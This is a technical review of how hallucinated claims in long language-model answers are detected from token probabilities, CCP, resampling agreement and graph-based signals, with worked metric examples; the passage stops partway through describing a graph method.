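# Which confidence signals best separate true from false claims in long language model answers

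## What is compared, and how the result is scored

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. When a user asks for a biography or an account of a disease, the answer often mixes correct statements with invented ones, called hallucinations, which read just as fluently. Looking up every statement would expose most hallucinations, but this takes time and requires a reference work that covers the subject. Researchers have therefore tried to detect them from the model's own behaviour.

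A confidence signal scores a single statement without looking anything up, and the score should be higher when the statement is true. In a typical study comparing signals, a model writes a long answer, such as a biography. A person or a second program splits the answer into claims, which are short, self-contained factual statements, checks each one against a reference source, and labels it "supported" or "not supported". Each signal then scores every claim, and a metric measures how well the scores match the labels.

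### Splitting an answer and labelling its claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for this routine. It judges individual claims because sentences are too coarse. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones. One biography in the data said that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on 25 November 2023, but Wikipedia gives November 2020. A single verdict on the whole sentence would hide the fact that the citizenship is right and the date is wrong.

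To collect the original human labels, Min and colleagues asked three systems (InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-assisted PerplexityAI) for a biography of each of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT drafted a list of the claims in each biography, and human annotators revised it. Other annotators checked each claim against English Wikipedia and marked it Supported, Not-supported or, if it was unrelated to the request, Irrelevant. A tenth of the data went to two annotators, who agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system. Answers averaged between 26 and 41 claims and cost $4 each to label.

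At that price, comparing many models requires an automatic checker. In Min and colleagues' checker, a language model splits the answer into claims, and a retrieval program fetches related Wikipedia passages for each one. A language model is then given the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?". The label is whichever of the two words has the higher probability or, where the provider hides probabilities, whichever word the model writes. Without the passages, this prompt would be almost identical to the one for P(True), one of the confidence signals under test, so only the retrieved evidence separates the label from the model's opinion. Checkers also make mistakes, which can favour one signal over another.

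Later studies follow the same procedure but vary the models and evidence. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) used GPT-4o both to split answers into claims and to check them, with evidence from Wikipedia and Google Search. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini-2.5-Flash for both steps and compared each claim with the subject's Wikipedia article. It excluded subjective claims from the claim-level results because they cannot be verified against a source.

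Min and colleagues count a claim as "supported" only if a chosen source supports it, so a true claim can fail because the source doesn't mention it. One biography said the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity, but his Wikipedia page has nothing on the subject, so the claim was labeled Not-supported. The method also makes three assumptions, which *OpenFActScore* (2025) restates: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. The metrics below also weight claims equally, so a low score on a wrong middle name counts as much in a signal's favor as a low score on a wrong cause of death.

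*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) labels entities, such as names, in the running text instead of claims. Its detector gives each token a probability of belonging to a hallucinated entity, and the highest probability among an entity's tokens becomes the entity's score. An entity counts as hallucinated if its label is "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Results for entities are therefore hard to compare with results for claims, even when the metric has the same name.

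### The four families of signal

The signals differ in what they read and in how much access to the model they need.

- Token likelihood combines the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. It adds almost no computation, but it needs those probabilities, and some providers withhold them.
- Resampling agreement sends the same prompt to the model several more times and measures how often the claim recurs in the new answers. It needs only text, so it works on any model that a researcher can query, at the price of the additional answers.
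- Self-assessment puts the claim to the model and asks about it. The model can write out a number or phrase (verbalized confidence), which needs text only, or the researcher can read the probability of the token "True" (P(True)), which needs token probabilities.
- A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations, the internal numbers behind each token, whether a claim is true. It needs access to those activations and a stock of claims with truth labels to train on.

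In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) order such methods by the stage of the computation at which they measure uncertainty. The first stage is the activations, followed by the token probabilities computed from them, and then the meanings of the finished answers. They argue that each step discards information. In their example, a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, is sampled several times on a mathematical question, and its answers agree with one another but are all wrong. The agreement suggests certainty, while the activations lie close to a direction associated with uncertainty. Discarding information can also help. On a question of opinion, token probabilities spread over many wordings of one view, and a method that compares meanings correctly ignores this spread.

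This ordering may give probes an advantage, since they read from the stage that holds the most information. Whether a given probe extracts the additional information has to be tested experimentally, and depends on the labelled data used to train it. The other three families can produce a score without labelled claims.

### Metrics for ranking

The main metric is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve itself matters little here, because the area has a simple meaning: it is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose an answer has three true claims with scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false claims with scores 0.6 and 0.3. That makes six pairs of one true and one false claim. The claims at 0.9 and 0.8 beat both false claims, which gives four pairs in the right order. The claim at 0.4 beats 0.3 and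 loses to 0.6. Five of six pairs are right, so AUROC is 0.83. In general, with $n_T$ true and $n_F$ false claims and $s$ for the score,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_T\, n_F} \sum_{i\ \text{true}} \ \sum_{j\ \text{false}} \Big( \mathbb{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{1}[s_i = s_j] \Big).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A tie counts as half a success. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

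Results from Bouchard and colleagues show what a middling AUROC means in practice. Their best signals reached an AUROC of about 0.80 on biographies written by Gemini-2.5-Flash. Discarding the lowest-scoring half of the claims substantially raised the share that were correct, from 0.72 to roughly 0.90, though about one in ten of the remaining claims was still wrong.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is computed from the same ranking. The usual estimate goes through the claims from the highest score to the lowest, takes the share of claims so far that are true at each true claim, and averages those shares. In the example the order is true, true, false, true, false, so the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and their average is 0.92. Random scores would give about 0.6, the overall share of true claims. Because this baseline changes with the share of true claims, AUPRC is reliable for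 comparing signals on the same claims but not for most other comparisons, including those between models. For one agreement signal on biographies, Bouchard and colleagues report a higher AUPRC with GPT-4o than with GPT-4o-mini (0.90 against 0.85) but a lower AUROC (0.72 against 0.77). GPT-4o had the higher baseline, since 79% of its claims were correct, against 65% for the smaller model.

A developer who wants to flag errors for a reader needs to know how many false claims the system catches before it raises too many false alarms. Recall at a fixed false alarm rate measures this. The developer flags claims from the lowest score upwards, stops before the flags cover more than a set share of the true claims, such as 10%, and reports the share of false claims flagged. In the example, a 10% limit allows no flags on the three true claims, so flagging must stop below 0.4. Only the false claim at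 0.3 gets a flag, so recall is 0.5.

Even a 10% limit on the false alarm rate can be lenient. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) found about 27 claims in a typical GPT-4o answer, with 92% of them supported, which is roughly 25 true claims and two false ones. At a 10% false alarm rate, a system would wrongly flag two or three true claims per answer and catch at most two false ones.

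Some papers report another ranking metric, the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how fast quality improves as you discard the least confident items. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) found that it correlated almost perfectly with AUROC on their computer-generated problems, each of which has a single right answer.

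### Calibration

A ranking metric ignores the size of the scores. Calibration concerns exactly that: among claims with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should be true. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the $N$ claims into bins $B_1, \dots, B_m$ by score, takes the gap between the share of true claims and the average score in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for the number of claims:

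$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{|B_j|}{N} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_j) - \text{conf}(B_j) \big|.$$

The same five claims can be split into two bins, one for scores up to 0.5 and one for scores above. The upper bin holds 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6; two of the three claims are true, the average score is 0.77, and the gap is 0.10. The lower bin holds 0.4 and 0.3; one of the two is true, the average is 0.35, and the gap is 0.15. ECE is therefore 0.12. The result depends on the choice of bins, and five bins of equal width would give 0.24 for the same scores. The difference is extreme here because there are only five claims, but this sensitivity is one reason to distrust small differences in ECE between papers.

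The Brier score is the average squared difference between each claim's confidence score and its label, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. It doesn't require bins, and it improves both when confidence scores more closely match how often claims are true and when they better separate true claims from false ones.

Halving every score keeps the claims in the same order, so the ranking metrics don't change. But the average confidence falls from 0.6, which equaled the share of true claims, to 0.3.

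| Metric | Original scores | Scores halved |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AUPRC (higher is better) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Recall at a 10% false alarm rate (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ECE, two bins (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.28 |

A signal can separate true from false claims reasonably well and still be poorly calibrated. Bouchard and colleagues tested PageRank, which measures how central a claim is in a network linking claims to sampled answers. On biographies by Gemini-2.5-Flash, it had a respectable AUROC of 0.77 but an ECE of 0.71. The PageRank values in a network add up to one, so with dozens of claims each value is close to zero, even though 72% of the claims were correct.

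A signal can also have a good ECE but a poor AUROC. With Qwen2-7B-Instruct on the LongFact questions, *Atomic Calibration* obtained an ECE of 3.5% when the model rated its own claims from 0 to 10, better than the 6.3% for resampling agreement. But the ratings had an AUROC of only 0.63, against 0.82 for agreement. A signal that gave every claim the same number, equal to the overall share of true claims, would have an ECE of zero but could not separate true claims from false ones.

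AUROC is therefore the more informative measure for separating true claims from false ones. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. With some labelled claims, one can stretch or shift the scores without changing their order, but this does not improve a bad ranking. However, Amit and colleagues found that replacing each score with the observed accuracy of its bin gave the lowest ECE and damaged the ranking, because claims in the same bin end up tied.

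### Pooled and within-answer AUROC

AUROC also depends on which pairs of claims are compared. Pooled AUROC compares true and false claims across all answers, while within-answer AUROC compares only claims from the same answer. An answer with no false claims therefore adds no pairs to the within-answer measure. A signal can do well on pooled AUROC by scoring true claims from answers to easy questions above false claims from answers to hard ones. If it gave every claim in an answer the same score, its within-answer AUROC would be 0.5, and it could not help a reader decide which parts of that answer to doubt.

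Papers use "macro" to mean different things. Amit and colleagues call pooled AUROC "macro-AUROC" and within-answer AUROC "micro-AUROC", while *Atomic Calibration* uses "macro" for a single confidence score on a whole response.

### The test sets

Five sets of prompts recur in the comparisons. The oldest is the FActScore biographies, for which Min and colleagues compiled 183 names with human labels and 500 without. *Atomic Calibration* and Bouchard and colleagues both use the 500 unlabeled names, each with their own models and automatic labels. Biographies suit the method because they consist of specific, checkable statements about people of very different prominence. But they are a single genre, and the same kinds of claim (birth, career, awards) recur across answers.

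LongFact is broader, with 1,140 questions on 38 topics in the version in *Atomic Calibration*. LongFact came with its own checker, SAFE, which also splits answers into individual facts but takes its evidence from live web search. According to *HalluLens* (2025), the original SAFE ran on GPT-3.5 with results from Google. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced the web search with retrieval from Wikipedia, and its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones.

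For WildHallucinations, Zhao and colleagues extracted 7,917 entities, including companies, medicines, software and video games, from a million real chatbot conversations. They asked each model, "In a paragraph, could you tell me what you know about [entity]?" Because 52% of the entities have no Wikipedia page, they checked the answers against web pages from the top ten Google results for each entity, about six pages on average. They dropped entities left with no usable page, so the most obscure subjects are missing. Across the 15 models tested, all from 2023 and 2024, the average share of supported claims ranged from 75% for Mistral-7B to 93% for Claude 3 Haiku.

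HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a collection of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The criteria apply to whole answers, so researchers studying individual claims or entities can reuse the prompts but have to produce their own truth labels.

FactScore-STEM-Geo is the newest of the five. Bouchard and colleagues built it to extend the biography format to other subjects. Its 400 questions ask for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves in the human body and mountains, and each category contains the 100 entries with the longest Wikipedia articles. Long articles give the checker plenty of evidence, but selecting for them favours well-documented subjects. Bouchard and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for obscure subjects, where hallucination is more likely.

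## Signals from token likelihood

Signals from token likelihood rest on the assumption that a model tends to give invented details lower probabilities than details it knows.

### From token probabilities to a claim score

The first step is to find the tokens that express the claim, which takes some work because the splitter often rewrites the model's wording. For example, it might split "Born in Bergen, she studied painting and moved to Oslo in 1921" into "She was born in Bergen", "She studied painting" and "She moved to Oslo in 1921", but the probabilities belong to the words of the original sentence. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, gave a GPT model the claim and the sentence and asked it to list the words of the sentence that help derive the claim. One word can match several claims,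 as "she" does here. For Vicuna 13b, an open model from 2023, they left out about 5% of claims, which had no match because GPT declined to answer or returned words that were not in the text.

Let $C$ be the positions of the claim's words, and let $P(x_j \mid x_{<j})$ be the probability of word $x_j$ given the prompt and all the text before it. The most direct signal, claim probability, multiplies these numbers:

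$$\text{Prob}(C) = \prod_{j \in C} P(x_j \mid x_{<j}).$$

If the model gave "studied" a probability of 0.9 and "painting" 0.4, the claim probability is 0.36. Each additional word shrinks the product, so a long claim can look doubtful merely because it is long. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the logarithms:

$$\text{Perp}(C) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{j \in C} \log P(x_j \mid x_{<j})\Big).$$

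Perplexity equals 1 when the model gives every word a probability of 1, and it rises as those probabilities fall. For the two words above, it is 1.67. Adding a third word with probability 0.9 would lower the claim probability to 0.32, which suggests less confidence, but would also lower the perplexity to 1.46, which suggests more.

Maximum token entropy uses the whole distribution at each position, including the words that the model did not write, and keeps the value from the most uncertain position:

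$$\text{Ent}(C) = \max_{j \in C} \Big( -\sum_{v} P(v \mid x_{<j}) \log P(v \mid x_{<j}) \Big).$$

The sum runs over all possible next words $v$. Entropy is zero when one word has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Fadeeva and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the maximum noticeably outperformed the average. Perplexity and entropy both rise with doubt, so using them as confidence scores requires reversing their signs. Both are common baselines for probes, for instance in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*.

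### Why raw probability misleads

Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a word may have a low probability:

- Doubt about which claim to make. After "She was born in", a model may divide its probability between years and countries. Either could continue a true sentence.
- Doubt about wording. "Painting" and "art" may compete for the same place, though both would convey the same fact.
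- Doubt about the fact. "Painting", "acting" and "sculpture" are rival answers to the question of what she studied, and at most some of them are right.

A model may give the words of a claim low probabilities because it doubts the fact, because there were many ways to phrase it, or because there were many other things to mention first. Only doubt about the fact bears on whether the claim is true, but claim probability, perplexity and entropy don't distinguish it from the other two causes. They can therefore indicate low confidence even when the model is sure of the fact.

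### Claim-Conditioned Probability

Fadeeva and colleagues' remedy is Claim-Conditioned Probability, or CCP. Instead of the probability of a word, it estimates the probability of the word's meaning, given that the model was going to make this type of claim:

$$\text{CCP}(x_j) = P\big(\text{Meaning}(x_{1:j}) \mid \text{ClaimType}(x_{1:j}),\, x_{<j}\big).$$

Here $x_{1:j}$ is the text up to and including word $j$. By the definition of conditional probability, this equals the joint probability of the meaning and the claim type, divided by the probability of the claim type. The derivation then assumes that each meaning belongs to only one claim type. "She studied painting" is always a claim about her field of study, for example. Under that assumption the joint probability is simply the probability of the meaning. Both quantities are now sums over candidate words:

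$$\text{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{k \in M} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k \in T} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}.$$

The $x_j^k$ are the candidates for position $j$. The set $M$ contains the candidates with the same meaning as the word the model wrote, and $T$ contains all candidates that would make the same type of claim.

Fadeeva and colleagues sort the candidates with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small classifier that decides whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They take the ten most probable candidates, substitute each for the original word, and compare the new text with the old. If the new text entails the old, the candidate has the same meaning and is included in both the numerator and the denominator. If it contradicts the old, the candidate is a rival answer and is included only in the denominator. If it does neither, the candidate belongs to some other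 claim and is excluded from both.

Suppose the model wrote "She studied painting" and had the following options for the last word.

| Candidate | Probability | NLI verdict | In numerator | In denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| painting | 0.40 | entails | yes | yes |
| art | 0.20 | entails | yes | yes |
| acting | 0.15 | contradicts | no | yes |
| sculpture | 0.05 | contradicts | no | yes |
| an unrelated continuation | 0.20 | neutral | no | no |

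CCP for the field of study is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75, compared with a raw probability of 0.40. If the model also gave a year of birth a probability of 0.40, with the other 0.60 on different years, every alternative would contradict the original and CCP would stay at 0.40. CCP therefore ranks the field of study well above the year, even though both words have the same raw probability.

CCP is never lower than the raw probability, because the numerator always includes the probability of the word the model wrote and the denominator is at most 1. It improves the ranking by raising the scores of some words more than others. In one biography of Madonna, CCP flagged the false statement that she had won 20 Grammy Awards, whereas claim probability flagged a correct statement.

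A claim's score is the product of the CCP values of its words. Function words such as "the" and "of" get a value of 1. This rule raised CCP's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.66 on Vicuna's biographies but slightly lowered the AUROC of plain claim probability. Replacing the product with the average or the minimum made CCP slightly worse.

### The original tests

Fadeeva and colleagues tested the signals on biographies of well-known people, with 100 names for each language. They generated the biographies with seven models, in English, Chinese, Arabic or Russian, and took the probabilities for each text from the model that wrote it. Some earlier work had used probabilities from a different "proxy" model. Fadeeva and colleagues object that the proxy might never have generated that text, so its probabilities reveal little about the original model's uncertainty.

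The truth labels for the English biographies came from the FActScore checker, running on ChatGPT. People labelled the claims in the other languages. P(True) was an additional baseline. The table gives AUROC.

| Model and language | CCP | Claim probability | Perplexity | Maximum entropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7b, English | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Vicuna 13b, English | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
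| Jais 13b, English | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, English | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Yi 6b, Chinese | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Jais 13b, Arabic | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Vikhr 7b, Russian | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

CCP leads in every row, by 0.01 to 0.07 over the next best signal. The reported margins of error are mostly between 0.02 and 0.05, so several of these leads would mean little on their own, but CCP's lead in all eight tests is better evidence. Even so, an AUROC of 0.66 means that a true claim scores higher than a false one only about two times in three.

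The two GPT models have the lowest CCP scores. For GPT-3.5-turbo, Fadeeva and colleagues suspect this is because OpenAI's interface returned only five candidates per token. That cannot be the whole reason, since claim probability doesn't use alternative tokens and its AUROC was still only 0.54. For GPT-4, they point to the small number of false claims, about 15 out of 200. Having so few makes AUROC noisy but does not by itself push it towards 0.5. The token probabilities of larger and more heavily tuned models may contain less evidence of error.

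All the signals also did worse when the test covered more of each biography. Fadeeva and colleagues suggest that models start with easy facts and move on to harder, less reliable ones. With GPT-3.5-turbo, CCP was not the best signal when the test covered only the first two or the first five sentences.

In a separate human evaluation, two annotators checked 100 of Vicuna's English claims against Wikipedia, and a claim counted as supported only if both agreed. CCP reached an AUROC of 0.78, ahead of maximum entropy (0.69), P(True) (0.68), claim probability (0.67) and perplexity (0.65). FActScore, which uses outside knowledge, reached 0.72. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that token likelihood can compete with such a checker.

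The evidence for this is weak. Only about 30 of the 100 claims were false, which leaves a sampling error of roughly 0.05 on each AUROC, about the size of the gap. FActScore also gives only yes-or-no verdicts, which produce many ties, and AUROC counts each tie as half a success. The sample also looks unusually easy, because CCP had an AUROC of 0.74 against FActScore's labels on these 100 claims, compared with 0.66 on the full set of Vicuna claims.

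### Later tests

Much of the same team repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025). They used GPT-4 to split the biographies into claims, match the claims to tokens and label them. GPT-4 reasoned step by step about each claim, and the paper describes no search for evidence. GPT-4's labels matched human ones for 98% of a sample of 97 English claims and for 89% of the samples in the other three languages. Each test had between about 1,000 and 3,100 claims.

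| Model and language | CCP | Claim probability | Perplexity | Maximum entropy | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, English | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Jais 13B, English | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Jais 13B, Arabic | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Vikhr 7B, Russian | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Yi 6B, Chinese | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

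CCP had the highest AUROC in four of the five comparisons and tied with P(True) on the Chinese biographies. Perplexity and entropy were no better than guessing in Russian and Chinese. Pointwise mutual information, which compares a claim's probability with and without the prompt, scored between 0.39 and 0.50. The claims whose probability the prompt raised most were therefore, if anything, more often false.

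Vashurin and colleagues left resampling agreement out of the claim-level test, arguing that new answers may diverge too much and omit the claim. CCP ranked first in this benchmark, but it was compared only with other likelihood signals and P(True). Other researchers, including Bouchard and colleagues, have since computed agreement for individual claims.

In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) extended the test from biographies to seven other subjects, including cities, films and historical events. They report only AUPRC, with false claims as the positive class. On biographies by Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, CCP scored 0.50, compared with 0.42 for mean token entropy, 0.41 for claim probability and 0.29 for random scores. CCP was the best untrained signal, or tied for best, on all eight subjects, but some of its scores were low. On historical events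 it scored 0.17, compared with 0.16 for entropy and 0.11 for random scores. Most detectors trained on labelled claims did better.

*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) also retested CCP independently, using four small open models from 2024 and 2025 (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 8B and Gemma 3 4B) and questions in English, French, Spanish and German. CCP had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.74 for entropy and 0.73 for token likelihood. SAR, which gives more weight to words that matter for the meaning, reached 0.75. At a 10% false alarm rate, CCP caught 48% of the false claims. With the threshold set so that 80% of its flags were correct, it caught only 23.5%.

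These scores are higher than most of the earlier ones, but the test was easier. The answers averaged 24.5 tokens, so the scores are weak evidence about long text. Dentan and colleagues also removed every answer in which their two automatic labellers, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, disagreed about at least one claim. This removed about 39% of the claims, and the discarded answers were longer on average.

Dentan and colleagues also define claims differently. They start a new claim at a punctuation mark or a common function word, which avoids using a language model to split each answer. This splitting takes 0.2% of the time needed to generate the answers, and every claim maps to tokens automatically. But the resulting fragments often make no sense alone, so the NLI model also receives the eight tokens on either side of the word in question.

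Measurements of the running time CCP adds vary widely. Fadeeva and colleagues measured an increase of 8%, or 3% with a smaller NLI model. Shelmanov and colleagues measured 8.6%, and Dentan and colleagues measured 124%. None of these figures includes the time taken to split the answer into claims, which required a large language model in the first two studies.

CCP did less well when Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested it on single words and short phrases in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* They labelled 18,785 of these in 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. CCP, token likelihood and entropy all had an AUROC of 0.57, although CCP had a higher AUPRC (0.25, against 0.17 for likelihood and 0.18 for entropy). SAR reached an AUROC of 0.67 and an AUPRC of 0.27. Focus did best on both measures, with 0.78 and 0.40. It scores only keywords, adjusts for how rare each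 word is, and passes uncertainty from earlier tokens to later ones that depend on them.

This test is weak evidence against CCP for two reasons. First, ChatGPT wrote the text but the probabilities came from Llama3-8B, which is the proxy arrangement that Fadeeva and colleagues criticize. Second, Yeh and colleagues counted neutral words such as "he" and "on" as correct entities. Focus assigns zero doubt to every word that is not a keyword, so part of its lead may come from dismissing words that nobody would suspect. Focus also uses the model's attention weights, which the fast attention software now in common use does not provide, so Dentan and colleagues left Focus out of their test.

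### Where the method breaks

Likelihood cannot reveal an error that the model gives a high probability. If the training data repeated a falsehood, the model may consider no other word likely in place of the false one, and CCP then has no plausible alternatives to compare it with. Among the examples that Fadeeva and colleagues list, "Van Gogh was a pastor", which the annotators rejected, has a CCP of 0.86, while the true claim "Tiger Woods is a professional golfer" has only 0.72.

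An early error can also make later errors more probable, because each token's probability depends on the text before it. Once a biography has placed someone at the wrong university, the wrong city may follow with near certainty. Vashurin and colleagues mention this kind of knock-on hallucination as a general difficulty for measuring uncertainty in generated text.

Another weakness of CCP is that it relies on the NLI model's labels. In the "painting" example, a person could study both painting and acting, so the NLI model might reasonably label "acting" as neutral. The denominator would then shrink to 0.65 and CCP would rise from 0.75 to 0.92, even though the language model's probabilities had not changed. If the NLI model instead labeled "art" as contradicting "painting", CCP would drop to 0.50. The same problem arises wherever several answers can be true together, as with awards, films or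 professions.

The size of the NLI model made little difference in Fadeeva and colleagues' tests. Versions with 22 million and 350 million parameters both gave an AUROC of 0.66 on Vicuna's biographies. The input mattered more, as AUROC was 0.66 with only the preceding words of the claim but fell to 0.59, slightly below plain claim probability, with the whole sentence up to that point. The longer texts with the original word and the new word were nearly identical, and the NLI model tended to output "entails" whatever the new word was. Dentan and colleagues found that the signals worked better in English than in the other three languages and attribute this to NLI models being stronger in English.

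All of these signals require token probabilities, and CCP also requires those of the alternative tokens. On Vicuna's biographies, considering five candidate tokens instead of ten lowered CCP's AUROC by 0.02, and considering more than eight brought no further gain. Many companies offer their models through interfaces that return only text, as Vashurin and colleagues noted in 2025, so outside users of these interfaces have to rely on signals that need only text. Dentan and colleagues reply that the company running the model is responsible for its reliability and can see the probabilities itself.

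## Signals from agreement among repeated answers

Because a language model picks its tokens at random, the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Facts that the model has learned well tend to recur across these answers, while invented details often change or disappear, and agreement signals rely on this difference.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the term "confabulations" for errors that change from one answer to the next. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes answers KRAS G12D. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model makes every time, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. Repeated answers agree on such an error, so it looks reliable by agreement signals,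 however many answers one collects.

There are four main ways to measure agreement. One can compare a claim with each new answer as a whole, match it to the closest statement in each answer, place it in a network of claims and answers, or turn it into a question and ask the model again. Bouchard and colleagues tested all four on biographies of the same 500 people written by Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. For every method except re-asking, they used ten resampled answers per prompt. They did not score claims by token likelihood, so we can't tell from their study whether agreement beats CCP.

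### Checking a claim against whole answers

The simplest design splits only the original answer into claims. It compares each claim with the full text of every new answer and averages the results. For a claim $s$ and new answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the score is

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \eta(y_j, s).$$

Here $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well answer $y_j$ agrees with the claim. Bouchard and colleagues obtained it from an NLI model, which gives a probability $p_e$ that the answer entails the claim, a probability $p_c$ that it contradicts the claim, and a probability that it does neither. Bouchard and colleagues compared three versions of $\eta$:

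- Plain entailment is $p_e$.
- Non-contradiction is $1 - p_c$.
- Contrasted entailment is $p_e / (p_e + p_c)$, which ignores the "neither" probability. An earlier method called LUQ-atomic uses this version.

The three differ mainly in how they treat answers that don't mention the claim. Suppose a model writes about the painter from Bergen five more times. One new answer repeats that she won a prize in Paris, and the other four don't mention any prize. Four answers repeat that she moved to Oslo in 1921, and one gives a different year. Suppose also the NLI model gives $p_e = 0.90$ and $p_c = 0$ when an answer repeats the claim, 0.04 and 0.01 when it omits the claim, and 0.02 and 0.90 when it contradicts the claim.

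| Claim | New answers | Plain entailment | Non-contradiction | Contrasted entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She won a prize in Paris | 1 repeats, 4 omit | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| She moved to Oslo in 1921 | 4 repeat, 1 contradicts | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Plain entailment ranks the move far above the prize, and the other two versions reverse the order. Non-contradiction scores an answer that omits the prize almost as high as one that confirms it. Contrasted entailment gives each omission a score of 0.8 because 0.04 is four times 0.01, even though both numbers are close to zero.

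On the biographies, plain entailment had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79, depending on the model, compared with 0.68 to 0.79 for contrasted entailment and 0.63 to 0.73 for non-contradiction. Plain entailment scored highest with all five models, though it led contrasted entailment by less than 0.01 on Llama 4.

This is probably because omitting a claim is evidence against it. New answers seldom contradict an invented prize, since nothing prompts the model to deny it. Instead, the model leaves the prize out or invents something else. Omissions are also very common. The resampled biographies together contained about three times as many distinct claims as the original, so many details must appear in only some of the answers. A score that ignores omissions therefore discards most of the evidence against false claims.

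Plain entailment also gives low scores to true but minor facts that the model leaves out of its new answers. The truth labels may hide some of these errors. Bouchard and colleagues instructed their checker to reject any claim that the Wikipedia article did not support, and such articles omit minor facts too. A true detail missing from both the new answers and the article would be labeled false, so its low score would count as correct.

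### Matching a claim to its closest counterpart

NLI models are less reliable on long texts, which is a problem for comparing one short claim with an entire answer. The second design therefore splits the new answers as well. It compares the claim with every unit of a new answer, keeps only the highest score, and averages these maxima over the answers:

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{s' \in y_j} \eta(s', s).$$

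Because the two texts are now similar in length, $\eta$ can also be a general similarity measure, such as the cosine similarity between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning).

Bouchard and colleagues tested this matching design only on sentences, because matching claims would have taken too many comparisons. On the biographies, its best version did worse with every model than checking the same sentences against whole answers, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.70 compared with 0.65 to 0.72.

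Matching by non-contradiction was barely better than guessing, at 0.52 to 0.60, probably because the formula takes the maximum score across a biography's sentences. Almost every biography contains some sentence unrelated to the one being tested, and an unrelated sentence doesn't contradict it. The maximum is therefore near 1 whether the tested sentence is true or false.

These results may understate how well matching works on longer texts. The biographies averaged only 80 to 96 words, short enough for an NLI model to process whole, and matching is meant for texts that are too long for that.

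### Centrality in a graph of claims and answers

The first two designs score each claim separately. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, also use the other claims in the answers. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes one answer at temperature 0, which means always choosing the most probable token, and four more at temperature 1, which keeps the usual randomness.
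2. The model splits all five answers into claims and merges them into a single list without duplicates.
3. For every claim and every answer, the model decides whether the answer supports the claim. If it does, a line connects the two. Five additional answers can join the network at this stage, for a total of ten.
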